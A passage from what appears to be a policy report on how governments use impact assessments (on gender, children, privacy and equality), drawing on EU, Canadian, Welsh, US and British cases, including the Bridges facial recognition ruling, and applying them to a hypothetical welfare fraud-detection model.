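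Spain and Romania made gender a factor in choosing projects. In Spain, an expert body scored how well applicants for urban development money had considered gender, and the authorities used the score in selecting projects. Romania gave extra points in one programme to projects with measures against sex discrimination. The effect on decisions is clearer here than in the Canadian cases, because the points counted towards selection. Applicants had a reason to consider gender, though they might also learn to write whatever earned the points.

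Sweden's national budget has the longest record of the cases here. Since 2004 the finance ministry has attached an annex to the budget bill that shows how economic resources are divided between women and men. The annex to the 2021 budget covered pay, pensions, benefits and taxes since 1995, and described the effect of recent reforms. This gives the Swedish parliament much more information than a statement that officials have considered gender. But the European Court of Auditors describes the annex only as good reporting, and does not identify any tax or benefit that the government changed because of it.

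The European Commission's assessment of the Erasmus+ programme for 2021–27 highlighted gender equality as an issue to address, but the draft law actively promoted it only in sport. The Commission also considered gender in its assessment of farm policy after 2020, but the auditors thought this had little effect on the proposal.

### Why officials make so little use of it

Researchers who study gender mainstreaming often begin with resistance from officials, who seldom refuse openly. According to a passage of the 2009 audit quoted on openparliament.ca, Transport Canada "considered their work 'gender-neutral'" and so thought the analysis was irrelevant. The officials may have sincerely believed this. Someone who plans roads may never have had to think about who drives and who takes the bus, and a form asking about gender won't necessarily make them start. An AI team could make a similar mistake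 if it regards its model as neutral because the model treats every data point the same way.

Another explanation is that nobody was clearly responsible for the policy. Mergaert and Minto complained that the Commission left it to everybody and nobody, and the auditors' findings fit that complaint. Between 2014 and 2019 the commissioner for gender equality was not instructed to lead mainstreaming across the Commission, and few departments had a person or unit responsible for it. The Commission had assigned a committee of departmental representatives to steer the policy, but the committee had no authority over the departments. The main exception was the department for development aid, which had a plan, its own gender experts, and a performance measure that tracked how many of its projects promoted equality.

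Officials may also lack the expertise to apply a general principle to their own subject. The Commission offered one optional introductory course, and none of the departments audited offered training on gender in its own policy area. An official in the agriculture department could learn what gender mainstreaming means without learning why payments by the hectare favour men. Canada has invested much more in training. Frances McRae, the head of Women and Gender Equality Canada, estimated in 2023 that 250,000 to 300,000 officials, parliamentarians and ministers' staff had taken courses. Many departments still did the analysis late or lacked the data for it, so training alone doesn't seem to be enough.

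Mergaert and Minto also distinguish between fitting gender into a policy's existing aims and changing the aims. For example, if farm payments are meant to support farmers' incomes according to the land they farm, an official can fit gender in by counting the women who apply or encouraging more of them to do so. Women will still receive less on average as long as they have less land. To change that, politicians would have to reconsider what the payments are for, and farmers with a lot of land would probably object. Similarly, Canada's apprentice loan makes training cheaper for women who are already apprentices, but does nothing about the discrimination at work that discourages others from entering the trades.

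This explanation covers some cases the other three don't. Competent officials who care about equality may still produce an assessment that changes little, because they have no authority to question the policy's purpose. In the welfare ministry, such officials could reduce the fraud model's errors for women, but would find it hard to question the profiling itself.

### The reply that audits miss slow change

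Defenders of gender mainstreaming say that it works by gradually changing how officials think, and that auditors who look for documents will miss this. McRae told the committee that "quite strong capacity" was developing across the government. She said departments had once thought a few experts were enough, but now recognised that everyone who works on policy has to understand the subject. After the 2009 audit, Conservative committee members argued in a statement published by the House of Commons of Canada that the central agencies had hired many more analysts for this work and that departments had become "proactive".

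This point has some merit, since auditors can only report what people can prove. Departments also made some progress, though slowly. In 2009, auditors found that many had done no analysis at all. By 2022, their main complaints were about late analysis, poor data and a failure to follow up.

But habits don't always last. According to openparliament.ca, a speaker at a hearing on the 2009 audit said that two departments once seen as role models had stopped doing the analysis, including the justice department, which pioneered it. The Commission's commitment also weakened for five years under former president Juncker. Women and Gender Equality Canada could test the defenders' claim of slow change by surveying the same departments every year and publishing the results, or by interviewing officials about decisions that are no longer sensitive. Unless the government looks for such evidence, it can't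 expect others to assume that the change is happening.

### How the predictions fared

All three views expected a legal or official duty to produce more assessments, and it did. A Privy Council Office official said in 2023 that every memorandum to cabinet now has a gender analysis. The sceptics were mostly right about timing and about admitted harms, since many departments started late and half of the analyses in the 2015 sample claimed no effects without good evidence. They were too pessimistic about the other eight analyses, which were complete, and at least one of which probably improved a programme.

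The assessments did poorly at bringing in other departments' knowledge, which advocates had hoped they would do. Canada's central agencies often withheld what they knew from the gender department, and the Commission bypassed its own gender institute. The experts had trouble getting the information or attention they needed even though they worked inside the same government and there were no commercial secrets to protect. Separate AI regulators would probably find it harder to get either.

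The evidence also supports the conditional view only in part. Detailed rules produced more analysis in the EU's regional and social funds, as that view predicts. But Canada has had a central reviewer throughout, the Treasury Board Secretariat, which can hold up a department's money. It still accepted weak analyses, because its staff had other things to check and ministers were waiting for a decision. A reviewer therefore needs both the power to reject a poor assessment and a reason to use that power when a rejection would delay something the government wants.

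## One combined assessment or several separate ones

The design of the form may partly explain why Canadian officials wrote about gender so much more often than European Commission officials did. Canadian cabinet papers usually have a section for gender analysis, whereas the Commission covers gender, if at all, within one large assessment of the whole proposal.

A government that wants officials to consider several aims can require a separate assessment for each, or one combined assessment. Separate assessments give each aim its own pages and often a specialist to read them, but officials have to describe the same proposal in each one. A combined assessment avoids that repetition and can show a minister where two aims conflict. But the officials who write it decide how much space to give each aim, and they may leave out the minor ones.

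### Six aims in one form

Before 2002 the Commission separately assessed effects on business, trade, the environment or gender, and only in some cases. It then merged these assessments into a single one for all legislation and major policies. Smismans and Minto's *Are integrated impact assessments the way forward for mainstreaming* (2017) examines whether the merged version served the six aims that the EU's treaties apply to all its work. It covers 35 assessments from 2011 to 2014, five from each of seven departments. Five departments were responsible for at least one of the aims, and the other two dealt with competition and the internal market.

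Smismans and Minto searched the assessments for words connected with each aim, such as "pollution" or "women", read the passages to check that they concerned that aim, and counted the paragraphs. If an aim was the main purpose of a proposal, they did not count it for that proposal, so the totals in the table vary.

| Aim | Place in the Commission's guidelines | Assessments that covered it | Paragraphs |
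|---|---|---|---|
| Social effects | Main heading | 30 of 30 | 766 |
| Environment | Main heading | 25 of 30 | 204 |
| Consumer protection | Part of economic effects | 22 of 30 | 148 |
| Fundamental rights | To consider throughout, where relevant | 19 of 35 | 169 |
| Non-discrimination | Part of social effects | 13 of 35 | 118 |
| Gender equality | Part of social effects | 10 of 34 | 39 |

Only three of the 35 assessments covered all six aims. Gender equality was the subject of 39 of the 1,444 paragraphs, or about one per assessment, though the average assessment was 53 pages long. Eleven of those 39 were in the assessment of the EU's education and youth programme. Four departments didn't mention gender equality in any of their 20 assessments, one of which was about food for infants. Even the justice department, which was responsible for gender equality, covered it in only two of the four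 assessments that counted.

The Commission gave officials more guidance on gender than on consumer protection, but they covered consumer protection far more often. Perhaps this is because officials who analyse markets already think about buyers. Most of the remaining text in the assessments concerned economic effects, procedure and the cost of regulation. The Commission's guidelines gave the most attention to economic effects and the cost of regulation, although the treaties don't list either among the aims for all policies.

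The most useful finding for anyone designing a form is that officials gave reasons for leaving out the environment more often than for leaving out other topics. Eight assessments included a reason for not analysing environmental effects, for example that the options did not differ in that respect. None included a reason for leaving out gender, discrimination or fundamental rights, and only one did so for leaving consumers out of part of its analysis. Smismans and Minto attribute this to the headings in the guidelines, which told every department to assess economic, social and environmental effects. Officials felt they had to account for a missing environmental section, but they could complete the social section without covering gender, which was one topic among many. A main heading does not guarantee an explanation, since five assessments left out the environment without giving a reason.

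A stated reason helps because outsiders can dispute it. An equality body can ask for the evidence behind "this model does not affect women differently", but it may never notice that a form didn't discuss women. Smismans and Minto therefore suggest making all six aims main headings, or at least requiring officials to explain why an aim is irrelevant. Most of the eight explanations were very short, though, and British departments have shown how easily officials can reuse a one-line statement of no impact. Requiring officials to list the figures their answer relies on would be better.

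Broad headings can also hide omissions. Every assessment had something on social effects, but three departments never mentioned social protection, and the internal market department never mentioned social exclusion. Similarly, an official could fill in the "fundamental rights" section of an AI assessment without considering the system's effects on children.

Counting paragraphs doesn't measure influence, since one paragraph on gender could change a law more than forty on employment. The figure for the environment probably includes the eight assessments that mentioned the subject only to dismiss it. The aims also differ in scope, as Smismans and Minto point out. Discrimination, for example, may have little to do with rules on diesel emissions. They had no separate assessments for comparison, but they think fundamental rights and consumer protection probably got more attention than they would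 have without the combined system. The study is good evidence that minor aims get little attention in a combined assessment, but officials might have skipped separate ones altogether.

### Children in combined assessments

When Flanders introduced a general regulatory assessment in 2005, it made the child impact report part of it. *Strategic Decisions in Setting Up Child Rights Impact Assessments* (Desmet and Op De Beeck, 2014) reports that children's advocates regarded the general assessment as a tool for deregulation, while officials thought it was neutral and the child report was one-sided. Even so, a large majority of the 48 people who answered the evaluators' survey approved of the merger.

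The two assessments did not cover the same proposals. The general assessment applied to regulations, the detailed rules made under a law, but not to decrees approving treaties. The child report applied to those decrees but not to regulations, which often affect children more directly than the law itself. The evaluators recommended that both assessments cover the same proposals. In 2013 the government dropped the child report for treaty decrees but did not extend it to regulations. Children lost little when treaty decrees were dropped, because the government can seldom change a treaty by the time it needs approval. But the government made only the change that reduced its work, and Desmet and Op De Beeck thought staff cuts made an extension to regulations very unlikely.

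Combined assessments elsewhere have often neglected children's interests. In Northern Ireland, officials can assess effects on children as part of the legally required equality assessment, but they rarely do, according to *Ex ante Children's Rights Impact Assessment of Economic Policy*. Mason and Hanna, who studied the New Zealand pilots, saw an opportunity to include children in councils' social impact assessments but warned that they might be overlooked there. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, however, recommended in 2016 that Ireland assess effects on children within a combined social assessment. Hoffman accepts that governments short of staff may have no choice but to combine assessments.

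Wales has argued for more than a decade about whether to combine impact assessments or keep them separate. Its government introduced a combined budget assessment to simplify the work and kept the core questions about children in the template, but then left the children's part out of the assessment of the 2020–21 budget. Committees of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, repeatedly asked for a separate child rights assessment of the budget. The government refused every time, saying the combined version gave a more holistic view. The children's committee then asked for a trial covering only health and social care, which the government also refused.

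In December 2025 most members of the Senedd Children, Young People and Education Committee asked again. The committee's *Welsh Government Draft Budget 2026/27* (2025) says the combined assessment gives "very little attention to children and young people" and notes that Scotland publishes a separate one. Scotland's human rights commission thought that assessment was badly wrong, so a separate document doesn't ensure good analysis. But it did give the commission a set of claims about children to dispute, while the Welsh committee had few.

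The Welsh Government has since improved its process. For the 2026–27 budget, it held workshops where officials from different departments examined the same evidence. In one, they traced how bus services affect people's access to education, jobs and health appointments, especially in rural areas. The Welsh Government's *Strategic Integrated Impact Assessment* (2026) says this discussion led to extra money for buses, including £5 million to protect services. If so, this is an advantage of working together, because transport officials filling in their own form might not have known how many students depended on a particular route.

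However, the government probably overstates what the workshops achieved. It also links them to £180 million for health and £112.8 million for councils, but both sums were part of a deal with the opposition party Plaid Cymru to get the budget passed. One workshop covered children's rights and family poverty, but the list of resulting changes has no heading for it. Some money for children with additional learning needs appears under local government instead.

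Women's groups were also disappointed. In *WEN and WWBG respond to the Welsh Government's Draft Budget 2026-27*, the Women's Equality Network (WEN) Wales welcomed the new approach and hoped it would reduce siloed working. In its later response, *Welsh Government Final Budget 2026-27*, it complained that the final budget documents made "little to no mention" of women.

### The welfare tool under each design

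The welfare ministry's fraud model might need separate assessments of privacy, equality, fundamental rights, security and effects on children. Some of these overlap in both subject and legal requirements, as the data protection and fundamental rights assessments do in the EU.

Suppose that 60,000 women and 40,000 men make honest claims in a year. The model wrongly flags 2,700 of the women and 1,200 of the men, and 1,600 of these people have children. (These figures are invented.)

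With separate assessments, someone has to write about those 1,600 families, because the child rights form covers little else. But the teams completing the five forms may give the ministry conflicting advice. The privacy team wants the ministry to hold as little personal data as possible, and may tell it not to record claimants' country of birth. The equality team needs that information to test whether the model treats immigrants fairly. The security team wants to keep the model's inputs secret, while the child rights team wants to publish enough for parents to challenge a decision. Each team may be right about its own subject. If they work months apart, they may also be describing different versions of the model.

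A combined assessment makes these conflicts easier to spot and settle. One team could suggest keeping data on country of birth in a restricted file that the ministry uses only for testing. But the same team will also write the summary, which might report that the model delays payment for 3.9 per cent of honest claimants and call the risk low. That figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the rate is 4.5 per cent for women and 3 per cent for men, and it leaves out the children entirely. Judging by the Commission's assessments, the team would quite likely omit both points unless the form specifically required them.

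### Shared facts and separate judgements

A third design would have the ministry collect the facts once and let each competent body judge them. Before testing begins, each body would tell the ministry which facts it needs. Besides error rates and the vendor's test results, these might include how many children live in the affected households, how long payments stop, and how the ministry protects the model from attack.

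The ministry then tests one version of the model and puts the results in a single file. Each body writes its own opinion under its own law, and the ministry responds publicly to each opinion, leaving out details that would help fraudsters.

With the invented figures, the equality body would see that the model flags honest women one and a half times as often as honest men, and might ask for a change to the model. The ombudsperson might ask the ministry to keep paying families while it investigates them. That would protect children even if nobody could improve the model, but a team of statisticians might not think of it.

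Flanders has tried parts of this design. Its Quick Scan is a short, shared screening of a proposal's social, ecological, economic and institutional effects. If the scan suggests that a proposal may affect children, officials must do the full child and youth report. It triggers other assessments in the same way, such as those on poverty and equal opportunities. Desmet and Op De Beeck like the idea but worry that officials will treat the scan as the whole assessment. Desmet also describes the Flemish Youth Division's opinions on child reports, which are separate judgements on a shared file, although the division belongs to the same government.

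Wales has a more independent example. In July 2026 the children's commissioner assessed a supplementary budget using the government's published figures. *The Right Way* (Children's Commissioner for Wales, 2026) concludes that the budget would be good for children overall and should go ahead. It welcomes £55 million for childcare, but finds no extra targeted money for children's mental health or for children in care. It also points out that an £8 million trial of £1 bus fares will help less in places with few buses.

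The commissioner could judge the budget only on the facts available, and the budget papers did not explain how ministers had considered disabled children, refugees or young carers. The ministry in the third design should therefore ask each body which facts it needs before collecting them. The Welsh assessment also came after ministers had published their spending plans, when it was late to ask for changes.

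The biggest weakness of a shared file is that all the oversight bodies rely on it. The IMA took DWP's fairness assessment partly on trust, and if every body used the same file, they could all make that mistake at once and seem to confirm each other's findings. At least one of them should be able to obtain the data and run its own tests, as journalists did with the Swedish model.

The design also burdens the smaller bodies more than the ministry might expect. A children's ombudsperson without a statistician would receive a file of error rates and have little idea whether to believe them. The bodies could share a technical team, as long as the ministry didn't control it.

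The bodies will sometimes disagree with each other as well as with the ministry. If the data protection authority wants the ministry to delete data on country of birth and the equality body wants it kept for testing, the ministry can't satisfy both. It might choose whichever advice costs less to follow. To prevent that, the law could let the bodies take the dispute to someone outside the ministry, who would have to decide it and publish the reasons.

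## What makes departments act on an assessment: sanctions, central review and courts

A ministry can collect good evidence, publish candid advice from every other agency, and still proceed as planned. People who hold the conditional view expect this to happen unless the ministry faces consequences for doing so.

In their account, the official who drafts a proposal has a deadline and a minister who wants the policy. Working out how it would affect women or children takes days, and the answer may be awkward. If nobody outside the department will notice a careless answer, an official who is busy rather than cynical may give one, because a careful answer would only help somebody else's cause. But if a careless answer can delay the proposal, the official has the same reason to get the assessment right as to get the budget right.

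Political scientists distinguish hard incentives (binding, precise and enforced rules) from soft ones such as training, guidance, networks and persuasion. Comparing governments can be a misleading way to judge which kind works, because governments that enforce a policy may simply care more about its aim. The fairest test compares two policies within one organisation.

### Targets and rankings in the European Commission

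Pollack and Hafner-Burton made such a comparison in the European Commission, which ran two gender policies at once. One, gender mainstreaming, relied on soft incentives. The commissioners who led it had planned to meet every quarter, but in 2007 they met once. The Commission compiled a report on its departments' progress in 1998 but did not continue the practice.

The Commission's gender equality policy was meant for every department, but much of the work stayed in the one that already dealt with equality. For 2007 the Commission listed 91 activities on gender equality across its 41 departments and services. The employment department accounted for 40 of them, and 17 departments had none, though some of those were services such as translation that make no policy. Only 11 of the 41 mentioned women or gender when they described their policies in their annual reports. One official told the researchers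 that gender was "not going to be the reason why your thing goes up or down".

The other policy aimed to get more women into senior jobs at the Commission itself. Three programmes between 1988 and 2000 had encouraged departments to do this but achieved little. A fourth, from 2004, set numerical targets. Each department had to write an action plan, put a senior official in charge of it, and report every year to the personnel department, which ranked the departments publicly. An official said it was "horrible" for a commissioner's chief of staff to have to explain that their department was one of the worst. Departments that fell far behind got binding recruitment targets. In 2007 women took 35.1 per cent of senior management appointments and 31.5 per cent of middle management ones, and the Commission met its targets at every level for the first time.

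Pollack and Hafner-Burton infer that hard incentives would have helped gender mainstreaming too. They may be right, but hiring is much easier to measure than the content of a policy. A department can meet a hiring target by appointing more women, and anyone can check the result. There is no similar figure for how well a fisheries law takes account of women. If the Commission had ranked departments by how many of their assessments mentioned gender, officials would have mentioned it more often without necessarily changing their policies.

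The hiring programme may also have worked partly because the commissioners in charge of personnel pushed it hard, and partly because the Commission was recruiting from ten new member states after 2004 and had more vacancies to fill. Even so, a ranking achieved within three years what more than a decade of encouragement in the same organisation had not.

An AI tool is closer to the hiring case than most policies are, because some of its harms can be measured. A government could set a target for the share of honest women whom a fraud model wrongly flags, and publish a ranking of agencies. This would not help with harms that nobody has thought to measure.

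### The Commission's central reviewer

The Commission's environmental policy had the same trouble with soft incentives. In 1993 the Commission told its departments to put a green star on any proposal with significant environmental effects and then assess it. The departments decided which proposals qualified. Several years later, a researcher found no reference to any such assessment in the Commission's documents. In 1998 the EU's heads of government invited ministers in nine policy areas to write environmental strategies, but some of the strategies mainly described what the ministers were already doing.

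In November 2006 the Commission went further and created a central reviewer, a body outside the assessing department that can return or block a poor assessment. At first this was a board of five senior officials, who read every draft impact assessment. The board had no formal power to stop a proposal, but it published its opinions and answered only to the Commission's president. In 2009 it sent back 37 per cent of drafts for revision, and departments had to explain how they had used its advice.

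The board and an independent study both reported that assessments improved, though their coverage of the environment may not have. Researchers who read 13 assessments from after a 2005 reform of the system found that ten covered economic effects in depth, while only five considered the environment at all. Some of these may predate the board, but later evidence is similar. Smismans and Minto found that some assessments in their sample left out some of the treaty aims. The board presumably read these, since they say it screened all impact assessments. They also thought the EU's court was extremely unlikely to annul a law over a faulty assessment. The board was therefore the main check, and its staff cared most about costs, benefits and procedure.

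Its successor, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, is more independent and more powerful. Four of its nine full-time members come from outside the Commission. According to the European Commission's *What it does*, a department needs a positive opinion from the Board, with or without reservations, before it can put forward a proposal with an impact assessment. After two negative opinions, only one particular vice-president can ask the commissioners to go ahead anyway.

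The Board uses this power, including on digital laws. It rejected the assessment for a law on telecoms networks once before passing it with reservations, as the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act* shows. In December 2025, the department submitted its assessment for a law to expand Europe's cloud and AI computing. The Board rejected it in January 2026, then rejected a revised version, and accepted a third in May, according to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

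In the first of these opinions, the Board complained that the department had not established why European cloud companies were losing ground, and that its benefit-cost ratios were "not plausible". By the second version, the department had changed the objectives and some of the measures as well as the text. So the review probably affected the policy, although the Board's opinions don't show which changes the department would have made anyway. The Board also made the department explain how its plan fitted with separate laws on cybersecurity, data and public procurement. This is a form of coordination across departments, and more than most of the assessments in earlier sections achieved.

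However, none of the three opinions mentions fundamental rights, equality or children. That omission may be reasonable for a law about computing capacity, but it fits the older pattern of departments improving whatever the reviewer checked.

The Board's reviews of evaluations of existing laws help to show how much its power to block matters, because it reviews major evaluations but can't stop a department from publishing a bad one. In 2023 it examined 50 impact assessments and found that their quality had broadly held up, but it gave more negative opinions on evaluations (Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *RSB Annual Report 2023*). In 2024 it found the quality of evaluations the worst it had ever seen, according to Regelrådet's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025). The lack of a veto could explain this, but so could departments caring less about old laws than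 new ones.

Regelrådet, Sweden's central reviewer, can criticise an assessment but can't block the proposal, so regulators can go ahead even when it finds their assessment inadequate. It issued a record 252 opinions in 2025 and found only 41 per cent of the assessments acceptable, down from about 60 per cent in recent years (Regelrådet's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026)). The fall could reflect stricter reviewing, worse assessments or both.

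### A reviewer can lose its power

The European Commission changed the rules in April 2026. Under its *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Board still rates assessments of major proposals, but it now only makes recommendations on more targeted or urgent ones. In extreme urgency, a commissioner can excuse a proposal from the normal standards, and the department then has up to three months after adopting it to publish an analysis. The Commission argues that the Board will see more proposals this way, because many previously had no impact assessment to review.

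The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had less power over a package of tax changes. The department submitted its assessment on 8 April. On 28 April, the day before the Board met, the Commission's president decided that the Board should not rate packages of this type. In *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation* (2026), the Board found that the assessment needed "substantial improvements", did not analyse the problem behind some of the measures, and did not support its estimates of costs and benefits. The Board had rejected the cloud law for similar faults and told the department responsible that it "must" revise its report, but it could only write that the department behind the tax package "should" do so.

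Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) points out a larger gap. As with screening, the body that wants a proposal decides how closely it is checked, because the Commission chooses which proposals count as targeted or urgent and the Board has no say. One ground for urgency is "political context", which could cover almost any proposal that a commissioner wants quickly. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately justified some of its earlier claims of urgency.

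The power to hold up weak assessments is also not enough. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat had that power but still accepted weak gender analyses. Unlike the Secretariat, the European Board has members whose only job is to review assessments, so they have no other work for a rejection to disrupt.

### Two American departments under one law

Since 2003, US federal agencies have had to assess the privacy effects of a computer system that holds personal information before they develop or buy it. Official guidance requires them to identify the risks, consider alternatives, and state what they changed as a result. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared two departments that assessed the same technology at about the same time. Both wanted to put radio chips, which a machine can read from a distance, into travel documents.

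The State Department planned to put a radio chip in every US passport, but its assessment was less than two pages long and did not mention radio chips. Since January 2003, officials had discussed the danger that an attacker could secretly read a passport from nearby and learn the holder's nationality. They did not ask for tests until February 2005, months after finishing the assessment. After public criticism, the department added shielding to the passport's cover, a lock on the data and encryption. The public's comments, rather than the assessment, led to these changes, which came a year late. By then nobody was asking whether a radio chip was the right choice.

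The Department of Homeland Security planned to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry. Its two assessments, of eight and 33 pages, explained how the data would flow and listed each threat with a response. The department's chief privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the design. The chip held only a number that linked to a database, so a stranger who read it would learn little. The department abandoned the chips in 2007 because they could not confirm that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy work made this flaw easier to see, though auditors had also found technical problems.

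The law can't explain the difference, since it was the same for both. In fact the duty was weaker for Homeland Security, because the guidance let agencies skip the assessment when the data concerned foreigners. Nor had courts or the White House put much pressure on either department. Bamberger and Mulligan offer three other explanations:

- Homeland Security had a chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who reported directly to the head of the department and had that person's support. Kelly also reported to Congress and kept the White House from editing the office's privacy assessments. At the State Department, the official responsible for privacy had many other duties.
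- Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people with experience in business, and placed some of them inside the teams that built the systems.
- Kelly persuaded the department to create an outside committee of privacy and security experts. Officials had to explain their projects to people whose reactions they couldn't predict, and psychologists have found that this makes people think harder about objections.

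The committee probably mattered less to the original assessments than to what came later, because the department wrote both in 2004 and announced the committee's first members in February 2005. Kelly's position looks like the best explanation. But it is hard to separate the effect of the post from the effect of the person who held it, and a comparison of two projects can't rule out other differences between the departments.

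The government's figures for 2006 show why a department should not be judged by its best work. Homeland Security lacked a complete, current assessment for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one, the worst rate among the agencies that Bamberger and Mulligan list. The State Department, which had written the seven-paragraph assessment, ranked among the best in government on completion alone. It reported completing 151 per cent of its assessments, apparently because it counted them differently.

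Kelly had left by then. The post stayed empty for ten months, and the next privacy officer had less experience and pushed less hard. The same department's record twenty years later is a good test of how long an embedded expert's influence lasts. By August 2026, the department had published or updated only a few privacy assessments that year, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments*. It had not updated its category for AI and data analytics since April 2025. One of the new assessments covers Helix, a Secret Service system that combines video, face recognition and number plates. The assessment lists many risks, including false matches, but the safeguards are mostly internal policy and training.

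Other systems have less documentation. Immigration officers can identify people from a photo of their face with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. In a letter from a coalition of campaigners, EPIC (2025) complained that the immigration agency had not done a privacy assessment specifically for the app, though the department's own screening document indicated that the app needed one. Although the law requiring assessments had not changed, EPIC also alleges in a lawsuit that the department withdrew its privacy policy for mobile apps in early 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes privacy policy for mobile applications from website*).

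### The equality duty and facial recognition in Wales

Courts are harder for a minister to reorganise. In Britain they can enforce the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. The duty requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability.

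Judges have made this vague phrase fairly demanding. An authority must consider equality before it decides, with an open mind, and it can't delegate the duty. It must also collect the information it needs. After doing all this, it can still choose a policy that disadvantages one group. In England it doesn't have to write an assessment, but most authorities do, because a document is the easiest way to prove that they considered equality.

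The most important case on AI is R (Bridges) v South Wales Police, which the Court of Appeal decided on 11 August 2020. The police had begun trials of live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned people in a public place, and software compared each face with a watchlist, usually of several hundred people. The system deleted unmatched faces almost immediately, and an officer checked both pictures in any match before the police acted. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued after he had been near two deployments, one while shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 and the other while protesting in March 2018. He lost in the High Court but won on appeal on three of five grounds.

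1. *Legal basis.* The rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. This breached the right to respect for private life.
2. *Data protection.* The police had written a data protection impact assessment, and it did discuss privacy. But it assumed that the scheme did not infringe the right to private life. It therefore failed to assess the risks properly or to propose safeguards for the two gaps that the court had found.
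3. *Equality.* The police had also done an early equality assessment. But they had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

On the equality point, the police relied on the manufacturer's assurance that it had trained the software on a good mix of faces. The manufacturer would not release the details, for commercial reasons. The court understood why a company might refuse, but held that the refusal did not relieve the police of their own duty. The police also relied on the officer who checked each match. The court replied that people misidentify faces too, and that catching individual errors is no substitute for asking whether the software is biased.

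Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and nobody had. It was enough that the police hadn't checked. They would also have struggled to check using their own deployments, because the system deleted the faces of people it did not match. This protected privacy but removed the data needed to test for unequal treatment. The argument over recording welfare claimants' country of birth involved a similar conflict.

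The court rejected Bridges's claim that the two deployments were disproportionate. It declared that the police had acted unlawfully, but did not ban the technology or order any particular test. South Wales Police accepted the ruling and paused its live deployments.

The police then made two substantive changes. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance on who may go on a watchlist and where forces may use the cameras. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police also had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. The laboratory reported in 2023 that the software's accuracy did not differ significantly by race or sex if forces used a strict enough threshold for a match. The software wrongly matched Black people more often at looser settings. These findings gave forces a specific setting to use, which no assessment had done.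 The laboratory also supplied knowledge that the police lacked, as advocates of assessments hope outside bodies will do.

The effect on other police software was weaker. Officers also use a separate face recognition system, which Bridges did not concern, to search stored pictures of suspects. In tests, it produced more false matches for Black and Asian people at some settings. This time forces had the evidence of bias, and police leaders raised the threshold to reduce it, but they reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The government published the test results in December 2025 and said it had bought a replacement.

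Live facial recognition has meanwhile spread. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for it, and in January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from ten to 50. Bridges led to better evidence and clearer rules, but it did not reduce use of the technology and may have made that use easier for police forces to defend. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the aim was to make the police use the cameras carefully or to stop them using the cameras at all.

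### What American environmental lawsuits achieved

The US has a much longer record of lawsuits over assessments. NEPA, its environmental assessment law, did not give any body the job of enforcing it. Its drafters seem to have assumed that agencies would comply, but many resisted. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, two developments that Congress had not planned changed this. A White House council gained more authority in 1970 and issued three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines, while judges began to hear lawsuits over missing or inadequate environmental statements.

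The judges' main power was to delay a project by issuing an injunction, which stopped a dam or road until the agency had done the study properly. This was expensive and embarrassing for a builder with contractors waiting. Bamberger and Mulligan report that agency staff credit outside oversight with making environmental values a normal part of their work. The Forest Service specialists whom Taylor counted had a stronger position in arguments with colleagues because ignoring them could lead to a lawsuit.

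In 1989 the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency can choose an environmentally harmful project as long as it has studied and disclosed the harm. But the threat of delay from a lawsuit gave agencies a reason to change projects before anyone sued.

This had considerable drawbacks. Full environmental impact statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House council. Litigation can add years, even though agencies win most of the cases. Opponents can also use lawsuits over procedure to stop projects they dislike for other reasons, including projects that would help the environment, such as power lines for wind farms. In 2023 Congress generally limited the statements to two years and their main text to 150 pages.

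The Supreme Court went further on 29 May 2025 in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County. A federal transport board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, mainly to carry crude oil. The board's environmental statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the board had not fully examined the effects of extra drilling at one end of the line and extra refining far away.

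All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. The majority said judges should show "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about how much detail to include and how far to trace a project's effects. It also said an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects, particularly ones it doesn't regulate. A flawed statement, it added, doesn't necessarily justify cancelling an approval if a better one would probably have led to the same decision. The other three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of the oil.

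There is a good argument for the ruling. A railway board knows little about refineries, which other agencies regulate, and no agency would finish an assessment if it had to study every consequence. But siloed agencies also use this reasoning to justify ignoring harms outside their remit, as in Dryzek's example of the tall smokestack. If a court applied similar reasoning to the welfare ministry's fraud model, the ministry would have to study wrongly delayed payments but might not have to study the resulting evictions, because those fall under the housing authority.

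The White House council withdrew its binding regulations on environmental assessment in the same year. Both forms of outside pressure that Bamberger and Mulligan credited with NEPA's success therefore weakened within a few months of each other.

### Do courts just produce longer documents?

Sceptics can point to those 3,600 pages. An agency that fears a lawsuit will add a section on anything a judge might ask about, whether or not it helps the decision, and the extra pages make the important findings harder to spot. Lawyers also start to control the text. They have good reasons to keep doubts out of it, because a statistician who writes "we are not sure this model is fair" helps anyone who later sues as well as colleagues.

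This objection is largely right about NEPA. The appeals court asked whether the board had discussed certain effects in enough detail, and an agency can always protect itself from that question by writing more. The court in Bridges asked whether the police had taken any step to find out if the software was biased, which they could only learn from a test. The laboratory's experiment was also defensive, since the police wanted to use the cameras again, but it produced new information.

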